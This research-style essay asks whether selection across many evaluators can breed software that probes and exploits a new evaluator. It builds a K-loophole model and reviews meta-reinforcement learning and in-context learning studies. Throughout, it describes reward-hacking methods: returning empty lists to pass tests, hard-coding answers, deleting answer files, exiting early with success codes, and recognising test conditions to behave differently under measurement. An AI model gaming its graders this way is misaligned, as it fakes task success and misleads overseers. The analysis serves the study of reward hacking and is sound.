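# Can selection across many evaluators produce software that probes and exploits a new one?

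## What does it mean for selected software to probe its evaluator?

Engineers produce some software by selection. An automatic process generates many variants of a program, scores them, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and repeats the cycle on altered copies of the survivors. Evolutionary algorithms do this with populations of programs. Reinforcement learning, the method behind many game-playing systems and much of the later training of language models, does something similar with a single system by making behaviour that earns a numerical reward more likely to recur. In both cases the result depends on the scorer, and software selected by a flawed scorer tends to reflect its flaws.

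Software that survives selection across many different scorers might not only reuse its old tricks but also test a new scorer, find its weak point and exploit it. People use the word "gaming" both for this and for much simpler behaviour, so we need some definitions before we can weigh the evidence.

### Evaluators and exploits

An *evaluator* is any process that scores a system's behaviour and so determines what survives, such as a suite of automatic tests, a reward function, the fitness function of an evolutionary algorithm, or a language model acting as judge. Test suites are the most ordinary kind. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolution, generates patches and favours those that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes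 failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The tests were a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers wanted. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes $R$ for the intended reward and $\hat{R}$ for the proxy. An *exploit* is behaviour with a high $\hat{R}$ and a low $R$. It scores well with an evaluator without doing what the evaluator was built to measure. Machine-learning researchers call the use of an exploit to raise a score *reward hacking*. As Wahi points out, in practice $R$ has to be estimated with another imperfect instrument, such as independently written tests or expert review. Some instruments detect exploits better than others. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*,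 gave problems to coding agents (language models that write and run code) that could easily cheat by hard-coding the test answers or editing the test files. A language model acting as judge detected the unambiguous cases well, while extra tests hidden from the agents improved detection very little.

GenProg counts passed tests and does not represent the difference between "in order" and "sorted". Selection of this sort is *blind*, meaning that it keeps what scores well without representing why it scores well. In a toy calculation by Wahi, a blind selector draws $n$ outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Of the five possible outputs, the one with the top proxy score is rare (a probability of 0.005) and nearly worthless (a true reward of 0.10). The selector returns this output whenever it is among the draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.995^n$ (about 5% for ten draws,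 39% for a hundred and 99% for a thousand). As $n$ grows, the selector examines more candidates but learns nothing, and the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 before falling towards 0.10.

Reinforcement learning on real software repositories can use hidden tests to supply the reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that such training reinforces behaviour that violates the intent of the reward just as it would reinforce a genuine fix.

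### The outer loop and the inner loop

The empty-list program never adapts to anything. All the adapting took place beforehand, in the *outer loop*: the slow selection or training that shapes a system. Some systems also have an *inner loop*, in which the finished system adapts quickly to the one evaluator in front of it. The terms come from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains systems to learn from reward. In the scheme that Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the outer loop draws a task from a distribution, lets the inner loop work on it for a "lifetime" of several episodes, and then adjusts the inner loop so that it earns more. With evaluators in place of tasks, and leaving out the discounting of later rewards, their objective becomes

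$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)}\left[\sum_{k=K+1}^{H} \hat{R}_e(y_k)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is whatever the outer loop sets (code or network weights), $e$ is an evaluator drawn from the distribution $p(e)$, and $y_k$ is the system's $k$-th attempt out of $H$. The system sees its scores on the first $K$ attempts, but they do not count toward the total. This is *meta-selection*, the selection of systems by how well they do across many evaluators, so that selection can act on the ability to adapt. The formula measures only the total score, and whether adapting is the best way to raise it depends on things like how much the evaluators differ and how many attempts the system has.

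The sorting example becomes a case of meta-selection if the outer loop selects patch-writers instead of sorting programs. Each patch-writer receives a broken sorting program and a test suite that it cannot read. It may submit ten patches, and it sees the score of each. The outer loop keeps the patch-writers with the best total scores across several hundred suites, written by different people with different oversights.

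While a patch-writer works on one suite, its code doesn't change, so it can adapt only through its memory of the patches it has sent and the scores they received. Adaptation is *in-context* when it happens at run time, through memory or the text in view, without changes to code or weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term for agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on context such as the history of their own actions and observations. Run and Ding (2026) interpret it more strictly in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They require the context to carry evidence that the system can use to change its later decisions, so responding to a prompt is not enough. The stricter interpretation is more useful here because a patch-writer can respond to a file name without learning anything about the suite.

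### Four grades of behaviour

Suppose a patch-writer gets full marks from a *held-out evaluator*, a suite that the outer loop never used, but the sorting program is still broken. Several mechanisms could produce that result.

The simplest case is a *fixed exploit*, one behaviour that games many evaluators without adapting to any of them. This patch-writer always submits the empty list. It succeeds on the new suite because that suite also fails to count the items. If it gets ten attempts at a suite that does count them, it will submit the empty list all ten times.

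A patch-writer with a *repertoire of exploits* chooses among known tricks by recognising familiar cues. In other GenProg experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe, one evolved program deleted the files holding the correct outputs, which gave perfect scores to itself and all its peers, and others slept forever to stay within a limit on processor use. *Coding or Cheating?* adds special-casing the test inputs and exiting early with a status that signals success. This patch-writer deletes the answer file where it finds one, sleeps where there is a processor limit, and otherwise sends the empty list. Unlike a fixed exploit, it behaves differently on different suites, starting with its first attempt. Separating the cue from the flaw would show that it depends on the cue. If someone leaves the answer file where it was but changes the suite so that a missing file counts as a failure, the patch-writer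 will still start by deleting the file.

Charles Ofria discovered cue-triggered behaviour by accident, in a case that Lehman and colleagues also report. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating. Ofria then removed the cue by making the test inputs look like the ordinary ones. Rates still crept up, because organisms now performed the tasks that speed up replication only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. The lineage had adapted to the new test through mutation and further selection, without any single organism having to work out a response.

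*Probing* means taking actions partly for what their results reveal about the evaluator. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes a similar use of the word in control engineering, where the inputs to an uncertain system should have both a "directing" effect, which moves the system towards a goal, and a "probing" effect, which reduces the uncertainty, and the two compete. A patch-writer that probes might first submit the broken program unchanged to get a baseline. Its second patch might write the last item of the output twice. No sensible test would give more marks for that, but the result shows whether the suite counts items. If the score holds, returning the empty list may well pass. If the score drops, the next patch can return a list of the right length filled with copies of one number, which will satisfy a suite that checks only order and length.

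Software counts as probing if its success on a single held-out evaluator rises over the attempts and its early attempts give up some immediate success to gain information. Neither condition is sufficient alone. A patch-writer that works down a fixed list of tricks also succeeds more often by the tenth attempt than by the first, but it never submits anything like the doubled item. Sensitivity to feedback is not enough either. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks that were meant to learn within their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, and the evolved networks simply reversed their most recent reward. The networks used feedback at every step, but only for a trick that relied on this alternation, and randomising the order put an end to it.

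A higher rate of cheating on a new evaluator is even weaker evidence of probing. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained language models in a setting that taught them to override the program checking their answers, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. One coding model's rate of reward hacking there rose from 0.04 to 0.41. The models also used a different technique on HumanEval, hard-coding answers to the tests they could see. *Countdown-Code* interprets this as a sign that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit proxies, which may be right. But hard-coding visible tests is a well-known trick with an obvious cue, and a model with a repertoire of known tricks would produce the same numbers, so the rate cannot show whether a model found the flaw by trying things out.

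Psychologists can test this more precisely by varying how many choices a person has left. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) describes a game in which people choose between two slot machines after seeing one play of the first and three plays of the second. Some games then allow one free choice and others six. People pick the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Their choices also become more random when more remain, so the researchers measured randomness separately, in games where both machines had shown two plays. Magnetic stimulation of one brain region reduced the information-seeking but did not change the randomness, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate processes. Varying the number of remaining attempts would also work on a patch-writer that can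 see that number. Sending the doubled item is reasonable with nine attempts left but wasteful with one left, so a system that still sends it on the last attempt is following a routine.

Another check is to replace the suite without notice after the fifth attempt. Software that probes its evaluator should lose marks and then start testing again. Run and Ding argue that average performance and success on held-out tasks cannot establish that a system adapts when conditions change, and they recommend measuring how it recovers after a shift.

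The last grade is an *explicit model of the evaluator used for planning*. Software can probe well without one. Beck and colleagues note that an optimal policy in meta-reinforcement learning can choose its next action directly from the whole history of actions and rewards, or it can first form a belief about which task it faces. A patch-writer that works directly from the history might have a learned rule ("score fell after the doubled item, so send copies of one number") and no internal description of the suite. A patch-writer with an explicit model represents what the suite checks, predicts the scores of patches it has never sent, and picks the patch with the best predicted score. In language models, this is close to what researchers call reward-seeking, which means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

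*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) summarises the classic test for planning, which was done on rats. Rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever, and brought the lever back. Moderately trained rats left it alone, as an animal would if it could connect the lever with the food and the food with illness. Extensively trained rats kept pressing, because they had never experienced a lever press that turned out badly. An equivalent test for the patch-writer is to wait until it has settled on the empty list and then show it a notice that the suite now counts items. A planner drops the empty list at once, while a system running on habit drops it only after losing marks.

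*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that strategies without any model can, under certain conditions, look like planning in a popular laboratory task meant to distinguish the two. The patch-writer's results could easily mislead in the same way. If such notices were common during selection, it may just be following a rule, "notice about counting, so drop the empty list", without modelling the suite. A convincing test would use a kind of change that the outer loop never included and check predictions about several odd patches, since software with a real model of the suite should get most of them right.

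### Two claims and a second question

The claim that selection can produce run-time inference is separate from the claim that this inference will be directed at an evaluator's flaws instead of the intended task. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) is relevant only to the first claim. It describes an approach in which an outer loop of reinforcement learning shapes the weights of a recurrent neural network (a network with internal memory) until the network's own activity implements a learning algorithm. That algorithm keeps learning when the weights are frozen, can have very different properties from the one that trained it, and solves new problems in or near the training distribution.

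The doubled item shows why the claim about flaws needs its own evidence. When the score drops, the patch-writer learns that length matters, which would also be useful to an honest repairer. The same probe can lead to a correct sort or a convincing fake, and the outer loop selects only on $\hat{R}$, so it does not favor either one if they score the same. An experiment in which a system adapts quickly to new rewards therefore supports only the claim about inference. Frequent cheating on a new evaluator may support neither claim, if a repertoire accounts for it. To support both, researchers need evaluators on which the system could find either a real solution or an exploit, a record of its attempts in order, and a measure of task performance that is independent of the score.

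Finding the weak point of an unfamiliar evaluator may require general competence, including a broad understanding of what evaluators are and why people build them. Or *narrow learned inference* may be enough, meaning run-time inference that works only within the family of evaluators used to select the software. The four grades leave this open because they describe how a system adapts, not how far the ability reaches. A patch-writer could probe sorting tests expertly and have nothing useful to try on a judge that marks essays.

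## When does selection favour probing over a fixed strategy?

A probe such as the doubled item in the sorting example loses marks, so the outer loop favours probing only if the patch-writer's remaining attempts make up the loss. A small model shows how many marks those attempts can recover.

### A model with K loopholes

Suppose every evaluator has exactly one loophole, equally likely to be any of $K$ kinds, and a system meets the evaluator for $T$ scored attempts. (In the earlier formula, $K$ was the number of unscored attempts.) Honest work earns $h$ per attempt, with $h$ between 0 and 1. Trying the right loophole earns 1, and trying a wrong one earns 0. Before its first attempt, the system can't tell which kind of loophole the evaluator has.

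The simplest search tries the loopholes in turn and stays with the first one that works. It makes anywhere from 0 to $K-1$ wrong guesses, all equally likely, which averages $(K-1)/2$. As long as $T$ is at least $K$, the search therefore earns $T - (K-1)/2$ on average, while honest work earns $hT$. Searching wins when

$$T > \frac{K-1}{2(1-h)}$$

With ten loopholes and $h = 0.6$, the threshold is 11.25 attempts. Over 20 attempts, the search averages 15.5 points, compared with 12 for honest work. Over 5 attempts, it finds the loophole only half the time, often too late to use it much, and averages 1.5 points, compared with 3 for honest work. (When $T$ is smaller than $K$, the search averages $T(T+1)/2K$ points.) Raising $h$ to 0.9 raises the threshold to 45 attempts, so a system that does honest work well has much less to gain from looking for loopholes.

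With $h = 0.6$, a search worth starting is also worth finishing, because each wrong guess uses one attempt but removes one candidate, which lowers the number of attempts needed by 1.25.

Trying loopholes in turn is at best a crude kind of probing, since the order of the guesses could be fixed in advance. A test like the doubled item can rule out several loopholes at once. Suppose each such test earns nothing itself but eliminates about half of the remaining candidates. With ten loopholes, finding the one that works then takes 3.4 tests on average, compared with 4.5 wrong guesses. With a hundred, it takes 6.7 tests compared with 49.5 wrong guesses, and the threshold at $h = 0.6$ drops from 124 attempts to 17. Selection therefore favours informative tests over a list of tricks only weakly when the list is short, but strongly when it is long.

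The patch-writers described earlier had ten attempts each. With ten loopholes and $h = 0.6$, they would earn 5.5 points by working down the list of loopholes, 6 by working honestly and 6.6 by using tests that halve the list.

### Changing the terms

The table gives the average total for three strategies when some assumptions change. In every case, honest work earns 0.6 per attempt and there are ten possible loopholes.

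| Situation | Honest work | One loophole every time | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts | 12 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 5 attempts | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 attempts, each wrong guess costs 1 point | 12 | −16 | 11 |
| 20 attempts, one loophole works in 90% of evaluators | 12 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 20 attempts, no scores shown | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 attempts, new loophole after the tenth | 12 | 2 | 11 |

A 1-point penalty for each wrong guess doubles the loss from searching, which doubles the threshold to 22.5 attempts. Uncounted attempts lower the threshold. Nine of them are enough to identify any of the ten loopholes, and searching then beats honest work whenever $h$ is below 1.

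When one loophole works in 90% of evaluators, a search that begins with that loophole is still the best of the three, but only by 1.5 points. A system that tries the common loophole once and returns to honest work if it fails gets most of that gain, averaging 19.14 points. Searching the other nine loopholes adds just 0.36 points, so if the memory or code for a full search carries any penalty, selection may never produce it.

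Trial and error can't help a system that gets no feedback. The system can't tell which guess worked, so every sequence of guesses averages one success in ten. This is the reasoning behind hiding scores as a defence. It doesn't apply to a system that can read the evaluator's code, because that system doesn't need trial and error.

The model also assumes that every evaluator has a loophole. If some have none, a system that tries all ten and then works honestly earns only 6 points over 20 attempts on each of those evaluators. It outscores a system that always works honestly overall only if more than about 63% of evaluators have a loophole.

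### Agents that learn not to learn

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) analysed a similar trade-off mathematically and then tested whether meta-reinforcement learning finds the best policy. Their agent's lifetime consists of $T$ choices between two slot machines. One machine always pays 0. The other pays an amount that varies around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. They draw $\mu$ once per lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. For our purposes, the safe machine is like honest work, and the noisy one is like an untried trick that usually turns out worse.

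If the agent spends its first $n$ choices on the noisy machine and then settles on whichever looks better, its expected total is

$$-n + \mathbb{E}\left[(T-n)\,\mu\; p(\hat{\mu} > 0)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after exploring. Exploring costs one point per choice on average, and the second term is what the agent earns later by switching to the noisy machine when that machine looks better. The best $n$ can be zero for two different reasons. If $\sigma_p$ is small, lifetimes hardly differ and the noisy machine is almost never the better one. If $\sigma_l$ is large compared with $\sigma_p$, the better machine may be well worth knowing, but the agent cannot identify it in time to benefit. Clean scores hide this second case in the K-loophole model. A flaky test suite, one that sometimes fails a correct patch, would make every probe less informative and push the threshold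 up.

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks over a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. The networks explored roughly where the mathematics predicted, and elsewhere they always chose the safe machine. The boundary between the two behaviours was sharp, and longer lifetimes moved it so that exploring was the better strategy in more settings.

Close to the boundary, chance also mattered. The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting weights, in a setting where exploring was slightly better. Some networks never used the noisy machine, and the others explored it to varying degrees. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies. So near the boundary, the same evaluators and training procedure can produce a system that probes in one run and a fixed strategy in the next.

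The K-loophole model suggests how a run gets stuck. Over 20 attempts, the search makes 4.5 wrong guesses on average, then scores once and has 14.5 attempts left. A half-trained system may find the loophole but not reliably use it again. To match honest work, it has to reuse the loophole in about 76% of the remaining attempts. Below that rate, selection acts against searching, even though a fully trained searcher would win. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes this failure in meta-reinforcement learning. When exploring sacrifices immediate reward and increases total reward only if good exploitation reliably follows, training on total reward can teach an agent to avoid exploring, and longer training doesn't help. The paper proposes training one policy to explore and a separate one to exploit.

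Lange and Sprekeler found similar behaviour in a small maze with three rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 places and the largest in any of 11. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked back and forth to the small reward. With longer lifetimes they searched for the medium reward and eventually for the largest. The adaptive agents also switched to the small reward near the end, when too little time remained to reach a better one. We would expect software that probes to be similarly sensitive to how many attempts it has left.

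Agents trained with one lifetime length did worse when tested with a shorter or longer one. A patch-writer selected on ten attempts per suite might therefore probe far too little if it had a hundred.

### Memorising the training evaluators

In the K-loophole model nothing identifies the evaluator in advance, but real test suites have file names, formatting and other marks of the people who wrote them. A patch-writer that recognises each training suite and has stored the loophole in it earns the full 20 points, compared with 15.5 for searching. As long as it can store all the loopholes, the outer loop will select this strategy, although the stored loopholes are useless on an unfamiliar suite.

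Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, called the general version of this the memorisation problem. Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can pick up a new one from a few examples. If one fixed function can solve all the training tasks without looking at the examples, the system has no reason to learn from them. In one experiment a network had to report how far an object had turned from its standard orientation. The researchers trained on only 50 objects, so a network could memorise the standard orientation of each and ignore the examples, which left it helpless with a new object. They define complete memorisation as

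$$I(\hat{y}^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0$$

Once the input $x^*$ and the trained weights $\theta$ are fixed, the task's examples $\mathcal{D}$ provide no further information about the system's prediction $\hat{y}^*$.

Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem by making tasks *mutually exclusive*, so that no single function could solve them all. In image classification they shuffled the labels, so the same character might be class 3 in one task and class 11 in the next. Yin and colleagues removed the shuffling from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. On new tasks with 20 characters and one example of each, a standard method got 7.8% right, against 5% for guessing. When they penalised the amount of information stored in the weights, accuracy rose to 83.3%.

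The runs that memorised object orientations also had lower training error than the runs that learned to use the examples. By analogy, a rising score on the training evaluators is a poor guide to whether a system is learning to probe, and it may be evidence that the system is memorising what works on each evaluator.

A search procedure should become easier to learn than a lookup table when there are enough evaluators, because the table needs a new entry for each one and the procedure doesn't grow. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested this in transformers, the network design behind most language models. They turned a set of handwritten digits into many tasks by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels. With few tasks, the networks memorised all of them and did not improve as they saw more examples. With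 more tasks, they used the examples to identify which training task they were facing, which didn't help on new tasks. Networks needed at least 8,192 tasks before they learned from examples on unseen tasks. After training on digits alone, they could then learn to classify pictures of clothing.

The middle stage could easily mislead someone who tests patch-writers. Scores would rise over the attempts on each familiar suite, as they would with real probing, even though the software was only recognising the suite. Kirsch and colleagues also found that the size of a network's working memory was a better predictor of its ability to learn than its number of weights, so the inner loop needs somewhere to store its results.

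In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured the change in a setting where they could calculate the ideal behaviour. Each task was a hidden set of eight weights, and a transformer had to use up to 16 examples to predict numbers produced by those weights. The researchers compared its predictions with those of a formula that is optimal if the training tasks are the only tasks that exist, and with those of ridge regression, which is optimal over all possible tasks of this kind.

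The change from memorising to ridge regression came between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks, or between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller network. Below the threshold, more training on the same tasks moved the network towards memorising. Above it, more training moved the network towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. Each doubling of the number of weights in a task roughly doubled the threshold. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the networks needed to see nowhere near all of them. If test suites behaved similarly, a system could learn to deal with new flaws after meeting only a small fraction of them.

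Later work makes the threshold look less final. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. With $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, and with $C$ for complexity in place of their own symbol, the balance between memorising and generalising is approximately

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta C(D)$$

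A positive $\eta$ favours memorising. $\Delta L$ is how much more accurately the memorising solution fits the training tasks, $\Delta C$ is a penalty for its extra complexity, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the network. Early in training $N$ is small, so the simpler general solution is favoured. The accuracy term grows as training continues, and a network that had learned to handle new tasks can go back to memorising. More tasks delay this return, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more.

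The two groups disagree about what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw networks above the threshold move only towards the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues, in a task about estimating the mix of balls in an urn, found a slow drift back towards memorising even above the threshold. But under their formula, the delay before memorising can approach infinity if the two solutions come to make nearly the same predictions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises a true cutoff, at about 7,000 tasks in its setting, above which a network never turns to memorising. A developer who trains for a limited time may not notice whether memorising is permanently prevented or only long delayed, but over a long run of selection on a fixed pool of evaluators, the difference could determine whether an ability to probe lasts.

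A learner trained on more tasks may also fit those tasks less well. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two kinds of learner and finds that greater task diversity narrows the gap between seen and unseen tasks for both, but makes one of them, a kernel learner, less accurate on the training tasks.

The diversity of a set of tasks depends on how much they differ as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as a point on a sphere, trains transformers on tasks from a cap around one pole and tests them on the opposite side. The transformers generalised once the cap extended to roughly 120 degrees from its pole, whatever the dimension of the tasks. A thousand sorting suites that all check order but not the number of items would occupy a very small cap. Selection on those suites would not favour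 a patch-writer that developed any test more general than the doubled item.

It also matters whether the evaluators come from a fixed pool. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that evolved to learn simple functions, but at first could learn only under the exact conditions in which they had evolved. The experimenters then tested each network in several new random environments every generation. They tried two to six, and five was the smallest number that consistently produced general learners. Five is far fewer than 8,192, but the lineage met new environments in every generation, so genes that helped only in particular environments were selected against over time. The functions were also simple enough that learning in five environments was about as hard as learning in all of them.

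None of these numbers carries over directly to test suites. Most of the experiments gave the networks correct answers as examples, while a patch-writer gets only scores for patches it generates itself. Work with language models is closer to the patch-writer's situation. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains agents by reinforcement learning over several episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests them on others, including Mastermind and mazes. The games differ so much that copying a policy from one to another is ineffective, so an agent has to work out each game as it plays.

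### When learning evolves

Biologists ask the same question about animals, whose behaviour can be inherited or learned. Lange and Sprekeler connect their work to a 1991 analysis by Stephens and to 2009 evolution experiments by Dunlap and Stephens. They say this research found that environmental change and predictability both affect selection for adaptive traits.

*Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2022) gives a more specific hypothesis from the biological literature about when plasticity should evolve. Plasticity, which includes learning, is the ability of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. It should evolve when conditions are predictable enough within a generation for an individual to adapt to them, but too unpredictable between generations for inherited behaviour to be good enough.

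The K-loophole model behaves this way if we treat each evaluator as one generation's environment. If every evaluator has the same loophole, a fixed exploit earns all 20 points and searching can't improve on it. Probing becomes useful when the loophole differs between evaluators. But if the loophole also changes halfway through the 20 attempts, the search has to start again and earns only 11 points, even if the change is announced, while honest work earns 12.

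Nisioti and Moulin-Frier simulated populations in which each individual inherits a preferred environmental state and a range of states it can tolerate. An individual with a wider range is less fit in its preferred state. In a constant climate with a single habitat, the tolerated range became very small. With many poor habitats, and with individuals competing only against others in the same habitat, wide ranges persisted even though the climate never changed.

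Individuals in this simulation don't learn, because each one's range is fixed at birth. The closest equivalent among patch-writers would be a fixed exploit that does moderately well on many test suites. A varied set of evaluators can therefore select for software that works broadly without inferring anything about its evaluator at run time.

*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) applies the biological theory to neural networks. Transformers stored answers in their weights when the environment was stable and learned from the context when cues were reliable. They first learned whichever strategy was easier to acquire, even when the other worked better in the end. An outer loop that stops early may therefore produce a fixed exploit where a longer run would have favoured probing.

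### Conditions for probing

Together, the model and the experiments point to five conditions under which selection favours probing:

- Evaluators differ in their flaws, in more ways than the system can memorise, and visible cues don't give the flaw away.
- Each evaluator persists unchanged for enough attempts to repay the search.
- Feedback arrives during those attempts and is clear enough to tell one candidate from another.
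- Probing is cheap, because failed attempts cost little or because one test rules out many candidates.
- No fixed exploit covers most of the evaluators, and honest work leaves marks to be gained.

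## How does meta-reinforcement learning build run-time inference into a fixed network?

In meta-reinforcement learning, the outer loop finds weights that control how each new score changes the network's memory, so the network can keep adapting after training ends. Two groups published the modern version in November 2016.

### One trial, step by step

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, treat the design of a learning algorithm as a reinforcement-learning problem in its own right. They train a recurrent network on *trials*. A trial is a series of episodes on one task, so for a patch-writer it would be a series of attempts at one test suite. With evaluators in place of tasks, the training goes like this:

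1. Draw an evaluator at random and clear the network's memory.
2. Let the network act. Its input at every step includes its last action and the reward for it, but nothing that names the evaluator.
3. When an episode ends, start another with the same evaluator and keep the memory.
4. When the trial ends, adjust the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.
5. Go back to step 1 with a new evaluator. After enough trials, freeze the weights.

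The memory is a list of numbers (256 of them in the simpler experiments), which the network recalculates at each step from their old values and the new input. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the whole trial, and $\gamma$ is a discount, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. The earlier formula for meta-selection allowed some free attempts. Here every reward counts, including any that the network gives up while it explores.

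Duan and colleagues tried this on slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network averaged 83.5 points. The Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for this kind of problem, averaged 82.8, and random pulling averaged 49.9. The researchers also trained networks to find a target in small mazes, with two episodes per maze. In new mazes, the networks took about 52 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second. Occasionally a network seemed not to retain the target's location and continued exploring.

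In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested their networks with frozen weights. In a control, networks that received every input except the reward performed at chance, so the learning within a trial depended on feedback.

In another of their experiments, the network saw two photographs, one worth 1 point and the other worth −1, and chose between them for up to ten rounds while they swapped sides at random. The test photographs had never appeared in training, yet a well-trained network chose the right one from the second round onwards, whichever it had picked first. A set of learned responses to familiar cues couldn't do that, because nothing about a new photograph marks it as the valuable one. But training was unreliable, and even with the best settings only 43% of runs reached top performance.

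### Why an early probe earns credit

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{s-1} r_s\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in weights that makes the action more likely. The inner sum, which runs to the end of the trial, is the credit the action receives. If the sum stopped at the end of the episode, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, a probe that helped only in later episodes would get no credit for helping. Both 2016 papers use more elaborate algorithms that assign credit on the same principle.

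Wang and colleagues built a task in which the network can give up points to gain information. It gets five pulls on eleven arms. Nine arms give 1 point and one gives 5, and the position of the 5 changes from trial to trial. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the arm that gives 5 (for example, 0.2 means the second arm). On the first pull, this informative arm earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for any of the others. It is a cleaner version of the patch-writer's doubled item, since pulling it sacrifices points and reveals which arm to pull next.

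Pulling the informative arm first and then the arm it points to earns 20.55 points on average, while trying the ordinary arms one by one and staying with the one that pays 5 points, once found, averages 11. The trained network learned to pull the informative arm once and then exploit the result. Thompson sampling, a standard method, had the true odds but searched the ordinary arms instead.

A half-trained network faces the same trap here as in the K-loophole model, though a shallower one. If it pulls the informative arm and then chooses at random among the others, it averages 6.15 points, compared with 7 for random choice throughout, so training at first discourages the probe. Probing beats random choice only once the network finds the 5 on more than 15% of its later pulls (chance is 10%), and it beats the one-by-one search only at about 40%. Wang and colleagues also gave the network a bonus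 for random behaviour and gradually withdrew it, which helps the network keep trying the informative arm until it can use it.

No term in the objective directly rewards exploration. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore as implicit, because a network that learns about its task quickly gets more reward in the remaining episodes.

### Inference over the training evaluators

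Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that this kind of training produces an approximation to Bayesian inference. Several evaluators could have produced the history $h$ that a network has seen so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it faces evaluator $e$ is

$$P(e \mid h) = \frac{P(e)\,P(h \mid e)}{\sum_{e'} P(e')\,P(h \mid e')}$$

where $P(e)$ is how often training draws $e$, and $P(h \mid e)$ is the probability that $e$ would have responded to the network's actions in the way it saw.

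The training data already follow this formula, so nobody has to program it into the network. Of the training trials that produce the history $h$, a fraction $P(e \mid h)$ have $e$ as the true evaluator. The network can't tell these trials apart, so its best response is the one that works best on average across them, which is also how an ideal Bayesian would respond.

Suppose half of the training suites are of type A, which ignores the number of items, and half are of type B, which counts them. The scores are a little noisy, so the doubled item keeps its marks with probability 0.9 under type A and 0.2 under type B. If the first probe succeeds,

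$$P(A \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

A second success raises the probability of type A to 0.95. If the first probe fails, the probability drops to 0.11. If the first probe succeeds and the second fails, it is 0.36.

Each success multiplies the odds of A against B by 4.5, and each failure divides them by 8. On a logarithmic scale, that means adding about 1.5 for a success and subtracting about 2.1 for a failure. A fixed network can therefore track the odds by storing these two step sizes in its weights and the running total as a single number in memory.

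How the network uses the total depends on the rewards. Suppose honest work earns 0.6, while the empty list earns 1 from type A and 0 from type B. On the last attempt, the empty list is the better choice if the probability of type A is above 0.6, whether or not the list repairs the program. One successful probe is enough to raise the probability above 0.6, but a success followed by a failure is not.

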